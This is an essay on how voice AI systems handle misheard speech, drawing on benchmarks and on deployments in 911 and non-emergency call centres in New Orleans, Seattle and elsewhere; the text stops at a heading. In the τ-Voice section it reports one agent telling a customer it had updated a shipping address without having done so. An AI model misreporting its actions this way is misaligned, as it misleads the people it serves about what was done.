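Two years earlier, Skantze's *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* had studied what people do with a bad transcript. Eight volunteers had to find their way across a simulated campus, guided by eight others who couldn't hear them. The guides saw only a speech recogniser's output, which showed doubtful words in paler grey and had a word error rate of about 42%. They could speak freely to the volunteers, through a device that distorted their voices.

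When the guides did not understand a volunteer, they said so only about a third of the time. In another third of cases they kept giving directions, and in the rest they asked about the volunteer's surroundings. For example, one volunteer said "I pass the wooden house now", which the recogniser transcribed as "yes crossing address now", and the guide asked whether the volunteer could see a restaurant sign. Questions like this led to significantly fewer non-understandings in the next reply, while the other two responses made no difference.

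Volunteers felt less successful in conversations where the guide more often admitted not understanding. The number of non-understandings had no such effect by itself, and most volunteers believed the guides had almost always understood them. Skantze concluded that systems should ask relevant questions and avoid announcing their failures. That makes sense for finding a building, because a wrong turn soon becomes obvious. It could be dangerous on an emergency line, because a caller who wrongly believes the address got through has no reason to repeat it. An emergency system can ask questions such as "What can you see from the window?", but it should still tell the caller that it doesn't have the address.

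### Speaking too clearly

People who think a machine has misunderstood them tend to over-articulate. *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998) compared pairs of identically worded utterances, one spoken just before a simulated recognition error and one just after. The main change after every type of error was in timing, especially the number and length of pauses. In the team's earlier work, repeated speech took 12% longer on average and contained 92% more pauses.

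People changed their speech more when the machine failed more often. When it made errors on 6.5% of their utterances, they only slowed down. At 20%, they also pronounced sounds more crisply and ended on a falling tone. This kind of speech helps human listeners, but recognisers of the time tended to handle it worse because they were trained on ordinary speech. Oviatt and colleagues describe a cycle in which errors make people over-articulate, which causes more errors.

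It's less clear that slow, careful speech still causes trouble. *You Sound a Little Tense*, a 2025 study of synthetic speech for language learners, ran Whisper on 72 phrases and found that slowing the speech slightly reduced errors overall, but Whisper's transcriptions of the key words were further from the right ones. This is weak evidence either way, because a slowed synthetic voice isn't the same as an exasperated person's.

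The extra pauses callers add when repeating themselves may now matter more than their pronunciation. A system that treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn can cut off a caller who says "Four. Teen. Mill. Lane." The system should wait longer after asking for a repeat than it did the first time.

When people corrected only one word, they stressed that word and said the rest of the sentence mostly as before. A narrow question such as "Which number?" should therefore lead callers to over-articulate less than "Please repeat that" would.

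### Do current models ask or guess?

A speech-to-speech model can give a fluent answer to a question it only partly received. *Pardon?* (2026) tests for this by covering part of a recording with noise. Sometimes the covered word doesn't matter, as when noise replaces "you" in "which city do you like the most?" When the noise covers information needed for the answer, a model passes if it says that part of the audio is missing or asks for it again, and fails if it gives any specific answer, even a correct one. The paper's examples of failure include confident wrong answers.

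A lucky guess should count as a failure on an emergency line too, because a system that guesses will sooner or later get an address wrong. But a model can pass the test just by saying it can't answer, while a system on an emergency line also needs to ask the caller again.

Other tests make guessing look rarer than it is. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) criticises a test that offers a list of answers including "none of the above". Including that option gives the model a clue that there may be no answer, and a model that must pick from a list can't invent its own. A voice agent on a call has no such list. The test also contains no speech, only animal noises, music and other sounds.

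*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of complete voice agents, has a more useful rule for when an agent should ask. Agents should allow for misheard letters, numbers and names, and clarify them before any action that changes a record or can't be undone. For a simple lookup, an agent may try its best guess and ask only if the lookup fails. For example, an agent could search a map for "Mill Lane" without confirming the name, but it should confirm the name before sending an ambulance there, because a mistake would then do harm.

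### Noise, accents and interruptions

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three full-duplex agents, meaning agents that can listen while they speak, from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The test had 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. A language model with a synthetic voice played the customer. A task counted as complete only if the company's database ended up in the right state and the agent had told the customer what it should.

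Given the same tasks as text, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85%. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear American voices, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The researchers then added each problem separately to the shopping tasks:

| Shopping tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise and a worse line | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
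| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions, coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered performance the most on average, but almost all of the drop came from two of the three agents. Together, the problems lowered performance by an average of 17 percentage points, a little less than the 21 points their separate effects add up to. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the exact figures may not hold for real speakers.

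The models date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones probably do better. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a larger test with 3,825 conversations, still took these results as its starting point in August. It also cites *EVA-Bench* for the finding that no system was good at both completing tasks and holding a conversation.

Ray and colleagues' results show that asking for clarification isn't enough. The researchers told every agent to have customers spell out names and email addresses, and to ask for the spelling again if an identity check failed. Misrecognised spellings at this step were still the main obstacle in the failed conversations they examined, and some agents stopped responding after repeated failures. The study counted completed tasks rather than questions, so it doesn't show whether agents asked more often when the sound got worse.

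One agent told a customer that it had updated the shipping address when it had sent no command to do so. The equivalent on an emergency line would be telling a caller "help is on its way" when nobody has sent any. A system should say that only after the dispatch software confirms it.

The agents also had trouble recognising when to stay quiet. OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people, while the other two ignored a little over half. In one conversation, a customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and Google's agent stopped to reply, "Sure, take your time." xAI's agent interrupted the customer 84 times per 100 turns. Emergency callers often talk to a patient or a bystander, so an agent that answers every remark could waste much of the call.

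### Asking only about the unclear part

The best response depends on why recognition failed. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) added small programs to a speech recogniser to distinguish damaged sound from clear speech that the recogniser can't handle, such as a rare name or an unfamiliar accent. For damaged sound, the system asks the caller to repeat what they said or find a quieter place. For a name or an accent, it asks for a spelling or an explanation. If both programs flag the same word, the system asks for the spelling, because repeating the word wouldn't help.

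With up to three rounds of questions, this method reduced word error rate by as much as 31%. The detectors still missed many errors, catching 68% of the wrong word pieces in damaged recordings but only 48% in accented speech. Another detector, for words the recogniser had left out, caught 40% of them after packet loss and 24% in echoing rooms.

The test also made the questions look more effective than they would be on real calls. A language model wrote the callers' replies, and in the main experiments a synthesiser read them all in the same clean voice, so even a caller with a strong accent answered the system's questions without it. Spelling out a name may help less with real callers, since the customer-service agents often got spelled names wrong.

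Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, tried to predict which errors a clearer repeat would fix. Their program learned from pairs of recordings of the same conversation, one from a distant microphone and one from a microphone close to the speaker. It gives each position in the transcript a score:

expected errors fixed = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

Here e is the probability that a clear repeat would fix an error at that point, d is the probability that the error consists of missing words, and ℓ is the likely number of missing words. With e = 0.6, d = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, a repeat should fix 1.2 errors. An ordinary confidence score can't estimate this for missing words.

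When the expected benefit of asking outweighs the disruption, the system quotes the words on either side of the gap, as in "I didn't catch what you said between 'fourteen' and 'Lane'." A language model then corrects only that gap, so it can't change the rest of the transcript.

The questions removed 16% of the word errors in recordings of meetings when the replies came from the close microphone, and 23% when a synthesiser spoke them. This took roughly five interruptions a minute. The 16% reduction lowered the word error rate from 30% to about 25%, which few frightened callers would think worth the interruptions. The method makes more sense for one or two facts, such as the address. Parashar and colleagues also warn that people with accents the recogniser handles poorly may face more interruptions, though the researchers haven't measured this.

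### Reading back what the system recognised

A system can read back an address in a separate question, such as "Forty Mill Lane, is that right?", or include it in the next question, as in "What has happened at forty Mill Lane?" The second way is quicker, but the caller has to notice any mistake and interrupt to correct it. *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs* found that people who discovered an error this way were less likely to get the conversation back on track, and took longer, than those whom the system had asked again. The man from Pisa missed the error in this kind of read-back. The system should confirm an address with a separate question.

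A separate read-back still depends on the caller paying attention and the system recognising "yes" or "no". Suppose, with invented figures, that the system reads back 1,000 addresses, 100 of them wrong, and recognises "yes" and "no" correctly 95% of the time. If every caller listens carefully, the system accepts 855 right addresses and 5 wrong ones, so 0.6% of the accepted addresses are wrong. If 30 of the 100 callers with a wrong address say "yes" without listening properly, it accepts about 32 wrong ones, or 3.6%. In this example, inattention lets through more wrong addresses than recognition errors do, and a caller who is watching someone collapse has good reason to be distracted.

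### How safe is a spoken "yes"?

A one-word answer gives the recogniser very little information. *SW-ASR* (Sharma, Naik and G, 2026) describes an emergency helpline that received more than 130,000 calls, of which fewer than 0.03%, or about 40, were genuine. The helpline filtered calls by using speech recognition to detect words such as "help", "fire" and "ambulance". Overall accuracy would be a useless measure for such a filter, because one that rejected every call would be right more than 99.9% of the time and miss every real emergency.

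The paper's experiments used a public collection of recordings of 30 short words, including "yes" and "no", and new recordings of the same words over phone lines and messaging apps. They didn't use the helpline's calls. A combination of Whisper and Vosk got 49% of the words right in the public recordings and only 11% over the phone. Accuracy over the phone rose to 35% when a language model matched the output to the list of 30 words, and to 51% when the model also had some surrounding context. There were only 300 phone recordings, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for "yes". The Whisper model was one of the smallest, so a current recogniser should do considerably better.

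Software that matches speech to a list picks the closest word on it, even if the caller said something else. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", the software treats a cough or "I don't know" as one of them, which turns a non-understanding into a misunderstanding. The list should always include an option for when no answer was clear.

Context may also help less than these results suggest. In the paper's example, the word to recognise is "cat" and the context is a sentence about owning a dog and a cat, so it contains the answer. A question like "Is he breathing?" doesn't reveal whether the reply was "yes" or "no". If the software relies on which answer is more common, it will worsen the bias that *CARB* found.

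Designers can reduce the harm from misrecognised answers by wording questions to encourage longer replies. A caller asked "Is he breathing normally, or not?" may say "he's not", which gives the recogniser more sound to analyse. Designers can also follow the decision rule and require stronger evidence before the system accepts the reassuring answer.

A key press doesn't need speech recognition. Each key sends a fixed pair of tones, so accent and slurring don't affect it. That makes "Press 1 if he is breathing and 2 if he isn't" a sensible fallback after an unclear reply, but none of these experiments compared key presses with spoken answers. Some callers who didn't press 55 were not safe, so a missing key press shouldn't count as a "no".

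### Calm callers and patient simulations

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. The people booking rooms were mostly students and university staff, and the researchers paid them according to how many bookings they completed. Skantze's volunteers were finding their way across a map on a screen. Most of the newer studies use no live callers. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers were more patient than real ones and had perfect memories.

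A real caller may shout, hang up or put the phone down to help the patient, so asking again would probably succeed less often on an emergency line than in these experiments. The ranking of the questions may be more reliable, because answering a narrow question takes less effort than repeating everything, and that should matter more under stress. But this is a guess until someone tests it with frightened people, or at least with good actors.

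### One caller, two exchanges

Suppose Rosa, whose accent the recogniser handles poorly, calls because her husband has collapsed. She says, "Fourteen Mill Lane, he's not breathing." A barking dog drowns out most of it, and the transcript contains only "Mill Lane".

In the poor exchange, the system asks Rosa to repeat everything, which was one of the least successful responses in the room-booking experiment. She slows down and separates her words, as Oviatt's speakers did. The recogniser transcribes "four-teen" as "four", and the system mistakes her next pause for the end of her turn and talks over "he's not breathing". It asks, "What has happened at four Mill Lane?" She is looking at her husband and doesn't notice the wrong number; callers are known to miss errors in this kind of read-back. She tells her daughter to hold on, and the system replies that she can take her time. When it finally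 asks whether her husband is breathing, it transcribes her faint "no" as the more common answer, "yes".

In the better exchange, the system puts Rosa in the queue for a call-taker after the first failure and asks her questions while she waits. It keeps "Mill Lane" and asks only for the house number, so she has one word to stress. It waits through her pauses. Because "fourteen" and "forty" sound alike, it reads the number back as "one four, Mill Lane", asks whether that is right, and goes on once she says yes.

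The system then asks whether her husband is breathing normally, and can't make out the reply. It asks her to put a hand on his belly and say what she feels, as dispatchers in Paris do, instead of choosing the likelier answer. Rosa has put the phone on the floor, and her answer is too faint to recognise. The system records his breathing as unknown, marks the call as a possible cardiac arrest, and passes the call-taker the confirmed address and the recording of her first sentence.

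## AI systems that answer or listen to emergency calls today

Rosa's call is invented, but many agencies already use AI on real calls. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes both centres that are still comparing products and centres whose callers already talk to a machine. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought AI should start with routine work, such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

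Most public information about these systems comes from the agencies that bought them and from local reporters, and neither usually has error counts to publish. Their accounts describe what each system does after a caller speaks, which is enough to infer much of what would happen to a caller the system can't understand.

### New Orleans: one question after a crash

New Orleans has used an AI agent on some 911 calls since autumn 2023. Hundreds of drivers may call about the same rush-hour crash, and someone reporting a heart attack then has to wait behind them, because the queue doesn't show what each call is about. The Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a reply to a newspaper story that the agency called misleading, explains how the agent works:

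1. Someone reports a crash, and the centre notifies responders.
2. Another call comes in from within 200 metres of the crash while every operator is busy.
3. The agent says that the caller has reached New Orleans 911 and asks if they are calling about the accident at that location.
4. If the caller says anything except "yes", in any language, the agent returns them to the 911 queue for a person.
5. If the caller says "yes", the agent says the centre knows about the accident. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and tells everyone else they may hang up.

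Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* describes a looser rule, in which anyone calling from within 200 metres goes straight to the agent. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* repeats the agency's version. The difference matters because callers lose very little by talking to the agent when every operator is busy, but when one is free, the agent delays callers who could have reached a person immediately.

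The New Orleans agent is well designed for callers it can't understand. It only has to recognise one word, and if it fails, the caller goes to a person. That should happen with slurred speech, an unfamiliar language or silence, whereas Britain's Silent Solution ends a silent call. The New Orleans rule also requires clear evidence for the one answer that could lead to the caller hanging up, in line with decision theory.

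Callers who are handed off still have to wait in a queue, because the agency's rule is that the agent answers only when no human call-taker is free. The agency doesn't say whether these callers keep their original place in the queue. If they go to the back, someone having a stroke near a crash could wait behind people who called later about the crash.

A false "yes" is more dangerous. The recogniser might transcribe a cough as "yes", or a caller who speaks little English might say "yes" without understanding the question. The instruction to stay on the line protects many people who were in the crash, but someone dazed by a head injury may hear only that they can hang up.

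Such cases are probably rare. Suppose 1,000 callers reach the agent, 50 are calling about something else, and the agent mistakes 2% of their answers for "yes". One caller would get the wrong message, while up to 950 others would leave the queue. That may well be worthwhile, but the one caller would be hard to find afterwards because the log would show an ordinary "yes". The agency keeps the recordings and says its compliance team has heavily audited the tool, but it doesn't seem to have published an error rate. One simple check would be to listen to every call logged as a "yes" where the caller called again within a few minutes.

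Karl Fasold, the agency's director, estimates that the agent saves call-takers at least two hours a day. Two hours is only a quarter of one person's eight-hour shift, but they are saved during surges, when the queue is longest. On its product page, *Emergency Call Triage*, the software's maker, Carbyne, advertises a 30% reduction in redundant calls.

### The Bourbon Street attack

On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, killing 14 people. Fasold told Government Technology that the AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a person, and that the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds.

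It isn't clear how much of this was the agent's fault. Both callers reached a person, as they were meant to, and 20 seconds is a short time. A human call-taker might also have started with "hit-and-run" after hearing that a truck had struck several people and kept going. It's also unclear from the article whether software or a person chose the classification.

It's also odd that the agent answered those calls. According to the agency's 2026 account, the agent takes a call only after someone has reported a crash and the centre has notified responders, so the first call about an incident should always go to a person. There may have been an earlier crash nearby, or the rule may have been looser at the time.

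The attack also shows a weakness that better speech recognition wouldn't fix. A witness could truthfully answer "yes" when asked about an accident at that location, and the agent would recognise the word correctly but still mistake the attack for an accident. Later callers often have new information, for example that the driver has a gun or a car is on fire. The agent asks them to stay on the line if they know more, but they can't know what the centre has already been told.

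Fasold told Axios that the agency is willing to use AI on its non-emergency line, where a mistake is an inconvenience, but would never take the chance on 911, where someone could die. Although the agent's job is narrow, it does answer 911 calls, and a false "yes" from someone with a different emergency is the kind of mistake he describes.

### Seattle: prompts to use the nurse line

In Seattle, software from Corti monitors emergency calls while a human dispatcher speaks to the caller. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that since December 2023 the software has suggested which callers to transfer to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The Corti system that researchers tested in Copenhagen, by contrast, warned dispatchers that a call might be more serious than they thought.

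This changes the possible effects of a recognition error. In Copenhagen, if the software missed the words that indicated a cardiac arrest, it gave no alert and the dispatcher carried on as usual. In Seattle, if the recogniser drops "chest pain" from a call that is otherwise about feeling tired, the remaining words could describe a caller suited to the nurse line. Having no transcript would probably be safer than having a partial one, as long as the software then shows no prompt.

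Dispatchers provide some protection against wrong prompts, because they hear the caller directly and the department doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt. But a prompt probably influences dispatchers most when they are unsure, and a caller who is hard for software to understand may be hard for a person to understand too. Nobody seems to have published data on how often dispatchers follow wrong prompts.

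Seattle's fire chief, Harold Scoggins, said the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace and tone, but he didn't explain how the software weighs them (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). If a steady voice makes a prompt more likely, the software could divert calm callers with serious emergencies.

The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, according to a 2024 press release from Corti. The department later told Beekman that the increase was 32%. If the prompts caused all of it and the total number of calls stayed the same, about 24% of the callers now going to the nurse line (32 out of every 132) would previously have stayed with the 911 service. The figure doesn't show whether those callers should have been transferred. Sayre had also hoped the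 prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at similar rates, but they didn't.

A caller wrongly transferred to the nurse line can wait longer for an ambulance because the city's contract exempts ambulances ordered by the nurses from its usual time limits. In 2022, the year before the live prompts began, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan was transferred to the nurse line and waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance, despite calling 911 back several times. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and the ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, which settled in summer 2026.

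In spring 2026, the department had no data to share on whether the software improves outcomes for callers. Officials told the city council in September that the University of Washington was evaluating it. The evaluators may have trouble getting the most important data, because the city doesn't track how long callers wait for ambulances that the nurses order. Scoggins acknowledged the lack of tracking in KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Sayre had already proposed using the prompts on more serious calls, saying in 2025 that the department had validated that the system could work.

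The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that a Seattle technology officer warned the fire department in 2019 that AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but the department apparently did almost nothing about them. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), her memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias.

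The concern about accents was reasonable, since Corti's software in Copenhagen had trouble with accents and dialects. But Seattle hasn't published results by accent, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the software there has the same problem. The experts EMS1 cites want the department to suspend the software until someone completes a public evaluation.

### Non-emergency lines

Far more callers speak to AI on non-emergency lines than on 911. Several US agencies use an agent named Ava. According to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin*, the Seattle startup Aurelian makes the version used in Wisconsin's La Crosse and Waukesha counties, where it has taken more than 50,000 calls. In Lake County, Indiana, an agent of the same name handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*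 (2026). *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026) reports on a trial at an Oregon centre that receives about 500,000 emergency and non-emergency calls a year for 32 agencies.

Some of these callers will have an emergency, so agencies offer several ways to reach a person:

| How a caller reaches a person | Example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| The caller describes an emergency | Clark County, Washington | The system recognises the words and how serious they are |
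| The caller uses a keyword | La Crosse County, Wisconsin | The caller chooses a listed word and the system recognises it |
| The caller asks for a person | La Crosse County, Wisconsin | The system recognises the request |
| The caller opts out | Arlington County, Virginia | The caller knows how, and can safely wait in the non-emergency queue |

The details come from *Meet AVA*, published by CRESA, Clark County's emergency communications agency; the news site Police1; and *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, which describes Arlington's system.

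The first three routes all depend on the system understanding the caller, so they could all fail for someone with slurred speech or a bad line. Callers may also not use the keywords, as the Finnish cardiac arrest calls showed. These products may well transfer a caller after several failed attempts, but the agencies' public descriptions don't mention such a rule, so a buyer should ask about it first.

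ClickOrlando's *‘Isn’t here to take your job’* describes a crash call handled by Ava, the AI system in Volusia County, Florida. The caller said nobody was hurt, but when a passenger mentioned chest pains, Ava automatically transferred the call to a 911 dispatcher. The system can therefore react to new information partway through a call, even from a second person, but we can't tell from this example how often it would miss the same words in a faint or frightened voice.

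Successes like this are easier to find than failures. When the system recognises an emergency, a dispatcher gets the call and can tell a reporter about it, but a missed emergency may look like a noise complaint in the records until somebody calls again or an officer arrives. In Volusia, dispatchers check that the entries Ava creates make sense before sending anyone. That should catch nonsense, but would probably miss a plausible mistake, such as the wrong street. No independent audit of these lines, and no count of missed emergencies, seems to have appeared by December 2026.

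Monterey County, California, is a rare source of data on how many calls an automated system completes. In a fact sheet from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, the county's 911 director says the system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them (30%) without a call-taker. The director calls the 30% an improvement in "operational efficiency", but in the same statement gives the increase in efficiency as 7–10%. Neither percentage shows how many of the 2,920 callers got what they needed and how many gave up.

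Such a system is useful during storms because many people call about the same few problems. Arlington first used its system when a violent windstorm brought many calls about fallen trees, power cuts and broken traffic lights. The county already had a web page for reporting these, so the system could send callers there. But a caller reporting a fallen tree may not mention at first that it has landed on an occupied car, so even a storm line should ask whether anyone is hurt or trapped.

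### Whether callers know about the AI

The New Orleans agency doesn't explicitly tell callers that they are speaking to AI, although Government Technology describes the voice as obviously not human. It also doesn't plan to announce when AI starts answering 311, the city's line for non-emergency requests. In Seattle, callers have no way to tell that software is monitoring the call. Beekman found no notice on the fire department's website in 2026, and the city hadn't reviewed the software under its surveillance ordinance.

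The same department takes more care over another Corti product, an app that helps ambulance crews with their notes. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) requires crews to tell patients about the transcription where possible, and to leave it off if a patient objects. 911 callers can't refuse the Corti software used on their calls, even though it may influence whether an ambulance comes quickly. Ambulance crews also check the app's transcript before a language model extracts medical details from it, then check those details.

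The difference is partly practical, since a crew can explain the app in a sentence, while a dispatcher shouldn't spend the first seconds of a cardiac arrest asking for consent to software. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that people call 911 because they have to, so a notice wouldn't give them a real choice. He also argues that someone wrongly diverted from the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. A public notice and a record of every prompt would help such callers find out without slowing any calls.

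Telling callers that they are speaking to a machine warns them that they may need to check what it has understood. A message such as "This is an automated assistant. Say 'person' at any time, or press zero" takes about five seconds, and the key press works even if the machine can't recognise their speech. A frightened caller may not take this in, so the system should repeat the message if recognition fails.

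### A handoff, step by step

Agencies usually describe their handoffs in a sentence or two, but a system can lose a caller at several points during one.

The system should transfer the call to a person when the caller uses emergency words or asks for a person. It should also do so when it fails to get a critical fact, such as the address or whether someone is breathing, unless another question is likely to get the answer before a person could pick up. Silence, screaming and repeated unclear replies should also trigger a transfer. Some triggers must work even when the AI has stopped, as the Copenhagen software did when its servers were overloaded. If an AI agent that answers the phone stops responding, separate telephone equipment should send the call to a person within a few seconds.

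A system that can't understand a caller should give a short, true message, such as "I can't hear you clearly. I'm getting a person. Stay on the line." This tells callers that the system hasn't understood, so they know to repeat the important facts, and it doesn't promise an ambulance that hasn't been sent. If the caller has to wait, the system should say so, because someone who expects an immediate answer may mistake a pause for a dropped call and hang up.

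In a blind transfer, the first system sends the call to another number and drops out, so if nobody answers, the call may keep ringing or disconnect. In a warm transfer, the first system stays on the call until the second person has joined. An emergency agent should use a warm transfer and keep recording during the wait, because the caller may shout something important to a bystander, and the sounds of an attack may be the only information the centre gets.

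*What to pass on.* CRESA says that the information Ava has gathered goes with the call, so callers don't have to start again. That saves time if the information is right, but it can also pass a recognition error to a call-taker who has no reason to doubt it. The record should therefore separate what the caller confirmed from what the system guessed. For Rosa's call, it might look like this:

| Fact | Record | Basis |
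|---|---|---|
| Address | 14 Mill Lane | Caller confirmed it when the system read it back |
| Problem | Possible cardiac arrest | System's inference, not confirmed |
| Breathing | Unknown | Two questions, no clear answer |
| Phone number | Supplied by the network | Not checked with the caller |
| First sentence | Six-second recording | Barking covers most of the words |

The screen should show breathing as "unknown" even if the software rates "yes" as slightly more likely, because seeing a guess could affect what the call-taker hears in the recording. For the same reason, the call-taker should be able to play the recording before seeing the system's interpretation of it.

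The call-taker can then open with "I have you at one four, Mill Lane. Is he breathing normally?" This gives Rosa another chance to correct the address and shows her that her earlier answers got through.

A caller who has spent 50 seconds with a machine should join the queue as if they had already waited 50 seconds. Which queue they join matters even more. In Arlington, callers who opt out go to the non-emergency queue, which is reasonable for someone who wants to discuss a parking problem with a person. But when the system can't understand a caller, it has no evidence that the problem is minor, so that caller should go to the emergency queue, or at least to someone who can listen to a few seconds of the recording and decide.

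If the call drops, the system should keep the incident open and alert a person, who can decide whether to call back, text or send someone to the address. NTIA's fact sheet promotes automated callbacks for busy centres. These suit someone who hung up while waiting to report a pothole, but not someone who may be hiding. The system also shouldn't close the incident if a callback goes unanswered, because the caller may be giving chest compressions or may have collapsed.

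There will probably be many times when no call-taker is free, because agencies buy these systems when they are short of staff. The system can then alert a supervisor or send the call to a neighbouring centre that has agreed to take it. Meanwhile, it can keep asking short questions and updating the record. The agency also has to decide in advance whether the system may request an ambulance by itself. For Rosa, the case for allowing it is strong, because her address is confirmed and her husband may not be breathing. The ambulance could set off while she waits, and a call-taker could cancel it later. If the system has neither an address nor a clear problem, it may only be able to move the caller to the front of the queue.

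### The case from short-staffed agencies

Agencies argue that without an AI agent, calls would often go unanswered. Milwaukee Magazine cites a 2023 industry survey in which more than a third of US emergency centres had over 30% of their jobs vacant. Fasold says his own agency is about 40% below full staffing. Volusia County Sheriff Mike Chitwood says he can't hire enough people or keep the ones he has. Dispatchers there also report less noise and fewer interruptions since Ava arrived, which could help them concentrate on the calls that need it.

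Queueing theory supports the argument, because waits grow very quickly when a centre is nearly full. The standard formula for a queue with several servers is

average wait = C × S / (n − a)

Here n is the number of call-takers, S is the average length of a call, a is the average number of call-takers needed to handle all the calls, and C is the chance that a new caller finds everyone busy. Suppose four call-takers receive 72 calls an hour, each lasting three minutes on average. Then a is 3.6, C is 0.79, and the average wait is 5.9 minutes. If a machine takes a tenth of the calls, C falls to 0.61 and the average wait falls by more than half, to 2.4 minutes.

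The benefit is smaller if the system takes only the easy calls. If those calls would have lasted one minute each, the average wait falls only to about 4.5 minutes. The number of calls a system answers, which agencies like to publish, is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps. Fasold's estimate of two hours a day is more useful because it measures call-takers' time. The formula also assumes calls arrive independently, which isn't true during a storm or after a crash, when a queue can grow much faster.

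Scoggins says Seattle's department has a limited number of units to send and a rapidly rising number of calls. Sending people with minor problems elsewhere frees ambulances for others, but it helps the service as a whole only if those problems really are minor. The department can't easily check that without following what happens to the callers.

### The critics' case

Critics worry that a few groups of callers will bear most of the mistakes. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argues that an agency can't be sure a speech system will work unless it has tested the system on all the accents, ages and disabilities among its callers. It adds that these systems tend to work best with relatively calm speakers. Laboratory evidence on accents and shouting largely supports these concerns, although newer recognisers make fewer errors overall.

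An AI system that shortens the queue helps nearly everyone who calls, including people with strong accents who get through to a person sooner. But the average wait can fall even if the system repeatedly misunderstands a small group of callers, who may spend longer with the machine before they reach anyone. An agency that reports only its average wait wouldn't notice these delays.

Some critics also expect AI's role to grow. Kevin De Liban, whose nonprofit TechTonic Justice advocates for low-income people, told Beekman that 911 callers will eventually talk to an AI agent instead of a person. New Orleans has limited its AI agent to calls about crashes for three years, which is some evidence that expansion isn't inevitable. Seattle, however, first used Corti's AI to review completed calls, then added prompts during live ones, and its medical director now wants prompts on more serious calls.

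These objections apply more to some systems than others. Aron Culotta, a computer scientist at Tulane University, told Government Technology that the public should demand transparency and accountability. His colleague Nick Mattei thinks AI can free up government resources in very well-contained uses. The New Orleans agent is close to such a use because it asks one question and sends unclear answers to a person. Seattle's prompts cover every medical call and can encourage a slower response, so they need stronger evidence.

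Pausing the two kinds of system would also have different effects. If Seattle switched off its prompts during the evaluation, dispatchers could still use the nurse line as they did before December 2023, though they might send more ambulances to minor cases. If a centre with a third of its jobs vacant switched off the agent on its non-emergency line, its call-takers would have to answer those calls too, and people calling 911 could wait longer.

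## Testing a voice system before it takes calls

The agencies that already use voice systems have published almost no error counts, so a new buyer has to run its own tests. It makes sense to start with cheap tests that put no caller at risk. Showing that a system is good takes thousands of calls, but these first tests are usually enough to reject a bad one. For example, if a system gets the address wrong in one call in ten, 20 test calls have an 88% chance of including at least one wrong address.

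### What to measure

An agency should write down its pass marks before it sees results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever its preferred product achieved. Word error rate can help find the cause of a failure, but an agency mainly needs to know whether callers get the right help in time. No official document seems to set numerical limits, so the marks in this table are suggestions for a system that answers urgent calls.

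| Measure | How to count it | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | Emergencies that the system closed or sent to a slower queue | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergency calls |
| Wrong addresses | Incidents opened at the wrong place, even if the system corrected them later | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 incidents |
| Confident errors | Wrong facts among those the system treated as certain | At most 6% |
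| Questions before handoff | Failed questions about the same fact | At most two if a person is free |
| Seconds to reach a person | Wait of the slowest 5% of callers, from the first ring | At most 20 seconds longer than without the system |
| Hang-ups | Callers who leave before the system or a person has dealt with the call | No more than on a line that people answer |

The 6% comes from the earlier worked example, in which the system could act only if it was more than 94% likely to be right. An address needs a stricter limit, so it has its own row.

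Hang-ups can hide other failures. A caller who hangs up after the second question never reaches the point where the system would have sent the ambulance to the wrong street, so a system that irritates callers can have a low error count. Testers should count a hang-up as a failure until someone has checked it.

Every accent group should have to pass, and the agency should publish the result for the worst one. An overall average can hide a small group's failures. If one test caller in 20 has a particular accent, a test of 3,000 calls includes only 150 from that group. But the worst result is partly bad luck. If six groups each have a true failure rate of 2% and make 200 calls each, there is about an even chance that at least one will show a rate of 3.5% or more. The agency should therefore retest the worst group with new calls before deciding how much worse the system does for that group than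 for the others.

### Recorded calls

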